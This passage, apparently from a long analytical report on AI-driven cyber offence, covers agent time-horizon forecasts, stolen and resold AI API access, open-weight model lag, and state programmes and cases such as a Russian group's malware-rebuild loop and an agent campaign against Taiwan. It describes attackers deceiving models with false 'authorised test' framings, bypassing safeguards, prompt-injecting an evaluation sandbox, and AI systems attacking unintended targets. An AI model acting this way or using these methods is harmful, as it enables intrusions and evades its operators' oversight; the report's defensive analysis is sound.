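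In the summer of 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that the token limit also affected the estimate. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a human would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

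When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the best models' horizon at 80% success rose from about 2 hours to 14. The trend for models released over the previous year also became about 60% steeper. Making the trend behind the 4.7-month estimate 60% steeper would shorten the doubling time to about 2.9 months, but this conversion is rough because the 4.7-month estimate came from a longer period. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain because it is extrapolated beyond the longest task in the set.

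Other groups have found similar rates with different tasks:

| Who measured | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR's data, as AISI analysed them in May 2026 | Software | 80% | 4.2 months |
| METR, November 2026 | Software | 50% | 3.6 months |

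Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and estimated that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours.

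Researchers know the growth rate of time horizons better than their actual lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human timings were consistently too long or too short by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon might really be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

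### What official assessments expected

In a May 2025 outlook to 2027, the NCSC considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks unlikely before that year and expected that skilled people would have to stay involved.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, the forecast has roughly held as worded. The public evidence shows exploit_agent automating only part of an attack, and nobody has documented an advanced attack that software ran from start to finish. But the forecast was based on the need for skilled people, and that reason is now much weaker. The Astra models got through a simulated hardened network without anyone guiding them.

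Haigh now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and that would include his own agency's outlook. The NCSC has since published a newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028. In November 2026, it went further in *Cyber chief*, warning that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency uses classified intelligence as well as public research, so it may know of attacks that outsiders don't, and outsiders can't check all of its reasoning.

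NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The PaperCut campaign and most of the year's other publicly reported criminal cases fit that expectation.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, but only in 3 of 10 attempts, which was still not reliable. By December, the two Astra models had completed 23 runs of a harder range without a failure, so the report's conclusion about reliability no longer held, at least in simulation.

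### The HACCA forecast with newer numbers

A March 2026 report introduced the HACCA, a system able to run a whole sophisticated cyber campaign unsupervised. The report estimated when one might become feasible by extending the trend in time horizons to the point where agents succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person one month (192 working hours).

The calculation has two steps. Dividing 192 hours by the current horizon gives the growth still needed, and the base-2 logarithm of that number gives the number of doublings. Multiplying the doublings by the doubling time gives the wait:

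months to wait = log₂(192 ÷ current horizon in hours) × doubling time in months

For METR's software tasks, the projection started from GPT-5.2's 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025 and reached late 2028 after 4.9 doublings of seven months each. For AISI's hacking tasks, it started from 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025 and reached about mid-2030 after 7.2 doublings of eight months each.

Both starting points are now out of date. With METR's November 2026 figures, the horizon is 27 hours and needs to grow about sevenfold to reach the target. That takes 2.8 doublings, or about ten months at 3.6 months each, which moves the target date to the autumn of 2027. This is about a year earlier than the forecast gave when it was published eight months ago.

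AISI's newer data lead to a similar estimate. The time horizon was 14 hours in mid-2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of the target. At 4.7 months per doubling, reaching the target would take about 18 months, until around the end of 2027. This estimate uses a stricter success threshold of 80%, but it combines a horizon measured with 50 million tokens and a growth rate measured with 2.5 million.

| Data | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date reached |
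|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original forecast | 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| AISI, original forecast | 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 8 months | 7.2 | Mid-2030 |
| METR, new figures | 27 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 2.8 | Autumn 2027 |
| AISI, new figures (80% success) | 14 hours, mid-2026 | 4.7 months | 3.8 | End of 2027 |

These dates illustrate how sensitive the forecast is to recent progress. They are not predictions of when a HACCA will arrive, because small changes in the assumptions move them a long way. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the date from METR's new starting point would be mid-2028. It would also be mid-2028 at the faster rate if a campaign needed six months of skilled work instead of one.

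The two METR figures also come from different tests. METR obtained the 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check, so part of the jump from about six and a half hours could come from the change of tasks. METR's tasks also mostly involve software. They may be a fair stand-in for setting up servers or improving a scaffold, but they are a poor one for deceiving an employee or deciding which of a company's secrets are worth stealing.

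Progress on benchmarks may also overstate progress in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than tasks a computer can mark. This objection is somewhat weaker for hacking, where an agent often learns at once whether an exploit or a password works, but it applies fully to the parts of a campaign without such feedback, such as judging whether defenders have become suspicious.

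With a 50% horizon of one month, agents would still fail half of their attempts at month-long tasks. GPT-5.2's horizon was about seven times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. If later models had the same gap, reaching 80% success on month-long tasks would take another 2.8 doublings, or ten months, which would move the projected date to the summer of 2028.

Whether failure matters depends on the attacker's goal. A criminal can make up for failures by trying more targets, as in the CAIRN campaign, but a spy who wants one particular company's research may get only one chance at certain steps. If a campaign has ten steps where a mistake would expose the agent, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get through all ten only about 60% of the time.

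These calculations do not account for stealth. An agent can complete every task in AISI's set without hiding, and The Last Ones had no penalty for triggering alerts. If agents improve more slowly at stealth or at sustaining themselves than at software tasks, the slower-improving ability will determine when a HACCA becomes feasible.

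## Where do attackers get the models that run their agents?

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off. Criminals can't buy that version. To get a capable model, they can deceive a commercial service, use a stolen key or account, buy access from a reseller, or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without its developer's supervision. These routes differ mainly in who can cut off the attacker's access.

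| Route | Who can interrupt it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a commercial service | The AI company | Refuse requests, monitor use, ban accounts |
| Stolen key or account | The rightful owner, the AI company or the cloud provider | Revoke the key, limit the rate of requests |
| Reseller | Whoever can cut off the reseller's own supply | Revoke its stolen keys, ban its accounts |
| Open-weight model | The developer, but only before release; afterwards, at most the owner of the hardware | Withhold the model, shut down a rented or hijacked server |

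Attackers can combine routes. Exploit_agent used both commercial and local models, so losing one supplier would not necessarily have stopped it.

### Deceiving a commercial service

GTG-1002 got Claude's help in 2025 by posing as a security-testing firm, and other state-backed groups have tried much the same with Google's Gemini. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT31, a Chinese hacking group, had invented a research scenario to get Gemini to analyse the results of tests against particular US targets. Another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week for help with its code. Gemini refused UNC795's requests for tools that broke Google's rules, and Google disabled both groups' accounts.

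A ban does little to slow an attacker who has another account ready. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen one Chinese group try to use a script that opens premium accounts, gets through the sign-up checks and immediately cancels the subscription. A second group used relay software to pool many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Pooling can also make an attack harder to recognise, as happened earlier when GTG-1002 spread its work across many accounts. In response, Google looks for the relays' network traffic as well as for suspicious accounts.

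Some supposedly independent criminal models depend on commercial AI companies. Xanthorox was sold underground as a model of its own, but Google found that it ran on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. The companies supplying those models could therefore have shut it off.

### LLMjacking

A business that builds software on a commercial model gets an API key, a string that the AI service uses to identify the business and bill it. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the business's expense. The security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Polish site that Google had seen only a few cases at the start of 2026 but now saw a whole ecosystem.

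Suppose the dental wholesaler uses a model to answer customers' emails, and the contractor accidentally publishes the key along with some code. A thief's program finds the key and tests it with a request too small to trigger a spending alert. The thief can then sell the key or use it to run an attack agent. If the agent breaks into another company, the AI service's records point to the wholesaler. Anthropic calls these three benefits of a stolen key loot, compute and cover.

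Mandiant handled several such cases in 2026, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. It saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. These companies needed professional help, so their bills are a poor guide to the typical loss. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which a software architect opened a bill in April for $25,000 of AI use he had not authorised.

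A company that doesn't use AI can still be a victim. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes several Mandiant cases in which intruders used stolen cloud credentials to turn on AI services that were off in the company's account. The wholesaler could follow every rule for protecting AI keys and still get the bill, because intruders would need only an ordinary cloud password.

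Two-factor authentication doesn't reliably help either. After someone logs in, their computer stores a session token, which shows the service that they have already logged in. A thief who copies the token can take over the session without the password or the second check, as Gizmodo explains. Thieves have also adapted some of their malware to search the settings files of coding assistants, which may contain API keys in plain text, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*.

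Cloud providers can limit the damage by capping the rate of requests. In a May 2026 case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before such a cap took effect (Shivam, *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*). Another attacker got around the limits by continually creating and deleting accounts inside the victim's cloud, while checking the victim's billing page to see how much was being spent (TechRadar, *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*).

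### The resale market

Many of CrowdStrike's 200,000 requests seemed to come from a reseller's customers. Google found that one group breaks into companies, while another runs services it calls LLM Mixers, which pool stolen access, meter its use and resell it. Help Net Security reported in November that these services charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one attempt at The Last Ones would cost between $10 and $2,500.

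One Mixer, Jet Night, sold unlimited use for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. A thief supplying it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left one victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need to sell some 16,000 monthly subscriptions to collect that much. The victim can therefore lose far more than the thieves earn, and the thieves have no reason to limit their calls because they don't pay for them.

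Jet Night announced several outages to its customers. Google thinks these happened because victims had discovered the theft and revoked their keys. Some sellers promise free replacements if an AI company blocks an account, and discounts reach 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. Revoking a stolen key protects its owner, but it may interrupt the reseller's customers only until the reseller gets another key.

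Attackers can also get cheap access through free trials. According to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026), Poison Claude, which sells access to Anthropic's models, advertised that it used promotional credits such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud service gives new accounts. Its operator could read every customer's prompts, which for a criminal might include victims' names and stolen passwords.

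Buyers can't be sure which model they are getting. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that sold discounted "Claude" but sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' real Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

### A month on stolen keys

The French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029 attacked European political organisations in the spring of 2026, running the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched containers, the ready-to-run software packages that developers publish, for keys left inside by mistake and tested each one it found. A relay on the hacktivist's own computer then rotated among the working keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

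The hacktivist tracked 42 organisations and broke into the internal systems of at least 14, taking between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, including details of party donors and members. With Claude's help, the hacktivist also built a search engine that combined the stolen files with tens of millions of records from older leaks, and published it on the dark web so that anyone could look up people linked to the targeted political movement by name.

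Each key's owner could have cut off part of this supply. The campaign lasted a month, probably because the attackers rotated between keys, which kept the extra use of each one small, or because nobody was monitoring usage. ShinyHunters affiliates were also able to use one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

### The search for an unreleased model

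The Russian-speaking criminal behind GTG-50020 targeted the AI industry. The first victim was an AI vendor that ran evaluations in an automated sandbox, an isolated environment. The criminal planted malicious instructions that caused the sandbox to expose its credentials, including the vendor's working keys for several AI providers. The criminal's systems automatically switched to these keys and kept attacking the vendor, partly at the vendor's expense.

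The criminal used the same method in the four-day campaign against roughly thirty AI companies, hoping to reach the unreleased Claude model. According to Anthropic, the criminal never reached the model or got into Anthropic's systems, and stole only customers' keys from the customers' own systems.

That account comes from the company with the most to lose if it were wrong, but the outcome is plausible because a customer's key gives access only to the models that customer may use, which exclude unreleased ones. Outside companies with early access, such as evaluators and vendors in trusted-access programmes, are the weak points, and Anthropic has seen attackers try to reach restricted models through them.

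### How far behind are open-weight models?

Attackers can run an open-weight model without an account or key that a provider could revoke. They can also train the model to stop refusing requests. It therefore matters to defenders how soon open-weight models will be able to do what the best commercial models do today.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens each. It then found the earlier closed model with a similar score and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored about the same as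 Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also matched these two models in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

On The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few cyber ranges to test on. It also couldn't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

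AISI warned against assuming that the lag will stay the same for future models. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. A four-month lag behind Opus 4.6 doesn't show that open-weight developers will reproduce those jumps four months later.

Newer results suggest that they have reproduced some of them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts in July, three months after Mythos Preview had first finished it in three of ten. In the same assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) also asked Kimi K3 to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, but it never gained full control. The best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights,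 TechInformed reported.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is the best open-weight model on a cyber index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, it scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. The index and AISI's tests measure different things, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits by itself, an ability that Anthropic had announced in Mythos Preview five months before. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison, but an independent experiment supports the claim about exploits.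 In Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published in the browser's code but not yet sent to users.

### What a few months are worth

If the best open-weight model is several months behind the frontier, the safeguards on commercial models delay the spread of an ability but don't prevent it. AISI calls this delay preparation time. Its length matters because hacking ability is growing quickly. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as those a frontier model can handle, and a model seven months behind, about 35% as long.

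AISI published the Astra models' results in December 2026, so if the lag is the same, an open-weight model able to defeat Zero Energy would appear by July 2027 at the latest. AISI's warning applies to this calculation too. Kimi K3's results show that an open-weight model can catch up on one test and remain far behind on another.

Anthropic used its lead over other developers to give selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. These discoveries protect the dental wholesaler only after the software makers write patches and the contractor installs them. If the contractor is two months late, as with the gateway, the wholesaler loses between a quarter and a half of the preparation time.

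Open-weight developers can slightly delay attackers' access to a new model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most cyber-capable models. Two weeks is enough time to warn people about a danger, but they usually need longer to fix it.

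### Is access still a barrier?

Google's analysts consider the cost of capable models the biggest problem for attackers who want to mount advanced attacks, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. Average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Criminals would be unlikely to pay more for stolen access to Claude or Gemini if a free model worked as well, although some buyers probably just want cheap help with ordinary work.

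As far as anyone has reported, criminals have also made little use of the strongest models. In the hacking cases that Anthropic described in September, attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The company found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, its most capable models. Test scores may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that these models can look strong on narrow tests but sometimes generalise less well, and he saw this in their weaker results on AISI's ranges.

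Hardware is a bigger barrier to running some models than others. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). At one byte per parameter, it needs about 2,800 gigabytes of fast memory, so it has to run on several expensive servers. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, needs about 320 gigabytes and fits on one server. Attackers can also rent computing power. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6.

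So the barrier matters most for attacks on difficult targets, where only the best models succeed. It does little to protect the wholesaler, because Kimi K3, an open-weight model, can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network once it has a way in.

Some attackers also run models on other people's computers without permission. The agent that Symantec captured looked for models that others had left unprotected, and criminals and state-backed groups have installed their own models on companies' cloud servers. John Hultquist of Google said that one of these groups was a Chinese espionage team that had previously attacked the United States. In a case that Mandiant investigated, an intruder set up AI software in a victim's cloud and asked the cloud provider for more graphics chips to run it. An unexpected request like that gives the provider and the victim a chance to notice the intruder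 before the victim is billed.

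## What are states building and using?

The state-linked groups that investigators have caught mostly used the same commercial models and free frameworks as everyone else. This is partly because Anthropic and Google can't see an intelligence service that runs a private model on its own servers. Governments can train or commission their own models, so they should depend less than criminals do on stolen keys and resellers.

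The public evidence comes in three forms. Strategies, budgets and requests to contractors show what a government wants, but not whether the technology works. Investigations of real intrusions show agents in use, but often leave doubt about who was in charge. Arguments from motive explain why a state would want an attack agent, but don't prove that it has one.

### American plans and money

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published by the White House on 6 March, says the administration will rapidly adopt agentic AI, its term for AI agents, to "securely scale network defense and disruption". "Disruption" could mean breaking into an adversary's servers to stop an attack, or only blocking the attack at home. The phrase appears in the part on emerging technologies. The part on offensive operations promises the government's full range of capabilities and mentions disrupting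 adversary networks, but doesn't mention AI. In Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the researchers who introduced the HACCA interpret the pledge as covering offence as well as defence, which is probably right.

The strategy contains no budget or timetable. Five days after its release, the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted that a promised action plan had apparently not been published. It was also unclear whether the administration would ask for new powers or resources for offensive operations.

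In the spring, Cyber Command, which runs the US military's hacking operations, requested $138 million for a programme called "AI for Cyber Operations" in the 2027 fiscal year, up from $5 million the year before. Jamison (2026), relaying reporting by Breaking Defense in *CYBERCOM Seeks Funding Increase for AI-Driven Operations*, writes that the money would pay for intelligence gathering, mission planning, target selection, malware analysis, cloud-based models and staff training. The programme serves both offence and defence, so $138 million is the most it would spend on attack agents, and the actual amount could be far lower. Congress can also cut the request.

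The Army has been more explicit about offence. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a platform that Army Cyber Command is developing. In one document, circulated to potential contractors, the command calls for agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" that can identify and neutralise targets. An agent that did this to an enemy's computers would clearly be an attack agent. But the programme is at an early stage, and "neutralise" could mean anything from locking an account to wrecking a machine.

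Other Army agents are already at work. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, described them at a conference a week before Biddle's article, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). In April a unit called Task Force Lexington began building agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. It has since mapped out a full team of agents for missions to run the Army's network, defend it, or "attack the network". Eubank said a human currently checks all of the agents' work. His staff review the agents daily and weekly to decide what they can do unsupervised, so the human check is a stage in training that the Army plans to relax.

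Some military agents are for defence. In Project Griffin, the Army is paying companies to develop agents that detect intruders on its own networks and respond to them. More than 100 companies or teams applied, and the Army expected to announce two awards in October.

Officials have also previewed a Pentagon cyber strategy that emphasises offensive operations, AI and closer ties to industry (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*). Together, these plans are strong evidence that the US military wants agents that can attack, but no evidence that it has used one against a foreign network.

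### GTG-20006 and the rebuild loop

The evidence for Russia comes from operations. In 2024, Microsoft reported that APT28, the military intelligence group that later used PROMPTSTEAL, was asking models about satellite communications and radar and getting help with simple scripts. In 2026, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking group that had automated much of its spying from start to finish.

Anthropic tracks the group as GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The link also fits the group's targets, which were more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies.

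Spies who write their own malware have long had to rework it, perhaps for weeks, whenever a security company finds a copy and publishes a signature for it. GTG-20006 gave this work to agents. Some monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware. When a piece of malware was detected, other agents worked out which parts had triggered the detection, changed them, rebuilt the program and tested it again. They repeated this until nothing detected it, then placed the new version on a disposable server for use against the next victim.

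The humans mostly edited the written instructions that guided these workflows. Other workflows registered web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who had fallen for them. Claude also carried out parts of the break-ins, including lateral movement, under the group's direction.

Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because attackers can now replace a tool faster than defenders can detect it. It sensibly adds "at least in theory", since it doesn't report how long a rebuild took or how often the new version survived in a victim's network. The case does show that a serious espionage group trusted agents to maintain its tools during live operations.

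The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the full development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days taking the kit apart. The group learned how the product worked, which components and suppliers it depended on, and details of a model the company had not yet announced. It also took more than 300,000 identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government's technology authority.

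To reach people who were hard to attack directly, the group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to servers that offered malware. It was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft had published its own report on this method in July 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source for it.

### GTG-10007 and the students in Changsha

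Anthropic also investigated a group of Chinese speakers, GTG-10007, who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates in computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

The group's system used a lead agent to divide reconnaissance, or the search of a network after a break-in, among many sub-agents working at once. Anthropic calls this arrangement a swarm. The system saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions in files between sessions, so a campaign could resume where it had stopped. The group targeted roughly 50 organisations around the world.

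Separately, agents searched for new flaws around the clock. They examined the software inside network and security appliances, identified possible weaknesses, wrote exploits and tried them on copies in the group's lab. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Models often report flaws that aren't real, but the group's lab tests confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product. The group also built working exploits for several families of appliances and tried to exploit appliances of those kinds at government organisations in several countries.

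Thirteen more agents ran on a schedule and collected public material, including US military and government web pages and contract notices. Another program summarised and scored the material, formatted it like an intelligence report and sent it to a portal for distribution.

That portal is one of the better reasons to suspect a state customer, since students have little use for digests of American military contracts. The foreign ministries and government networks on the target list also suggest one, and Anthropic calls the effort an espionage operation. But its account names no sponsor, and other facts don't fit a state operation well. The agents scanned foreign governments, but the humans did hands-on hacking only against victims inside China. They took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company and got into a retailer's live systems. A Chinese intelligence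 service would have little reason to steal from Chinese companies this way, since it could presumably request such data.

The students may have worked for a contractor that sells to the state and hacked local companies on the side. They may also have been building a collection of exploits to sell, or a portfolio to impress an employer. Until recently, analysts could have argued that only a state-backed team could run continuous zero-day research while pursuing 50 targets at once. This case shows why Anthropic now says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack.

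### Two experiments that Google saw

Google has linked two other agent frameworks to Chinese espionage groups with more confidence, but both were less advanced. Help Net Security summarised them in September. One group asked Gemini to help design a system that would observe a target, reason about what to do next and then act. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets before it got past trying to build the system.

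The second group combined several existing products. It used a model-switching program to prompt Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex, which wrote exploits and phishing messages and fixed errors. An open-source framework called Phalanx then automated the exploitation, and another program collected credentials after a break-in. Google described this as experimentation. Because the group switched between three companies' models, each company saw only part of its activity.

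### Tracing the attack on Taiwan

In August 2026 newspapers reported that autonomous agents had attacked an Asian government in July. The story came from Dream, an Israeli security company, which briefed the Financial Times before publishing a blog post on 12 August.

Dream had found a 160-megabyte archive online with 1,395 files from the attackers' workspace. According to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*, the files described a four-day campaign with up to eight agents working in parallel. The agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They ranked possible routes and re-ranked them as they learned more. When a technique failed, one agent searched the internet for an alternative. The operators had built the system from OpenClaw and Hermes, the free framework that the DeepSeek operator had used in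 May, and had told the model that the operation was an authorised test.

Dream did not name the victim, but the Financial Times did, citing an unnamed source. A day later, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that attackers from overseas had used AI agents against its agencies in July. The ministry described a mixture of manual hacking and help from agents (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*), which is a more modest claim than Dream's "end-to-end autonomous" attack. Both descriptions could be honest, because the ministry had seen what happened on its own networks, while Dream had seen the agents' files, which would record the agents' work more fully than anything the operators did by hand.

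The ministry also said that agents can use backup and test systems to reach other targets, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The dental wholesaler's forgotten trial server would be one such system.

The figures for stolen accounts and records come from Dream, which declined to share its data with Reuters. Reports also differ on whether the agents broke into Taiwan's nuclear safety agency. Reuters says they scanned it for weaknesses, whereas *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) says they moved into it. Because scans are routine, the discrepancy is worth resolving before anyone cites the case as an attack on nuclear safety.

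No one has shown that a government was responsible. The operators wrote to one another in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and Dream thought it highly probable that they were connected to China, but it didn't attribute the attack to any country or group. Taiwan's statement didn't mention China either. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* nevertheless called it an attack by a nation-state. The operators' language is evidence of who they were, but it doesn't show that they worked for a government. The students in Changsha also wrote in Chinese. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, described the attack to SC Media as "near-autonomous", because humans had chosen the targets, set the objectives and assembled the framework.

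*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) describes another Hermes agent at work in the same month. The researchers found its files on a server that the operators had left open between 9 and 13 July. The agent was mapping the Thai finance ministry's network unsupervised, and the operators had malware ready on the server. The researchers class the operation as espionage. Hermes has appeared in three seemingly unrelated cases in three months, so investigators can infer almost nothing about an attacker's identity from its use.

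### Why a state would want autonomy

States can't hire enough hackers. The Just Security article cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, on Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine. Within weeks of the 2022 invasion, Russia had used up the access and tools it had prepared, and its operators fell back on cruder attacks against whatever they could reach. A state with capable agents could have kept more sophisticated operations going, because it could copy an agent in minutes instead of spending years training a person.

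Running many copies of an agent also lets a state attack many targets at once. A human team has to choose which ministry or power company to work on, but a state could set agents on every bank or defence contractor in a country and have staff look only at those the agents broke into. Speed matters most just after a patch comes out, before most machines have installed it.

A fourth attraction, which matters more to spies than to criminals, is a lower risk of detection. An implant, a malicious program that stays on a victim's computer, normally sends information to its operators and waits for orders, and defenders can notice each exchange. GTG-20006 extracted hundreds of gigabytes of data, and a transfer that large can look odd from a ministry that usually sends little. The Just Security article describes hypothetical implants with a small AI model that would read the files on the victim's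 computer and send back only the few useful pages.

Malware such as PROMPTSTEAL has to call a model over the internet, so it replaces one kind of suspicious traffic with another. A model small enough to hide on an office computer would avoid these calls, but for now it would be much weaker and might send back the wrong pages.

These motives apply to any government that hacks, including Iran and North Korea. On RAND's scale, a standard operation by either country can take up to 100 people, so software that replaced even half of those people would be useful. Both governments therefore have a reason to build attack agents, but that doesn't show whether they have built any.

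### What holds states back

Unreliable agents are a bigger risk for spies than for most criminals, because a few failed logins could undo a year of work to get near one target. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous". He pointed out that AI systems had already knowingly attacked computer systems other than their targets.

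Some military leaders have weighed the same risk and reached the opposite conclusion. The US Navy's new AI strategy adopts a Pentagon judgement that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment, meaning systems that don't reliably do what their makers intend. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* explains that the passage is part of a "wartime approach" to approvals. The passage concerns military AI in general, from planning software to shipboard assistants, but an officer could cite it to justify deploying an attack agent early. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, similarly said at Eubank's conference that fear should not stop the Army from fully embracing the technology.

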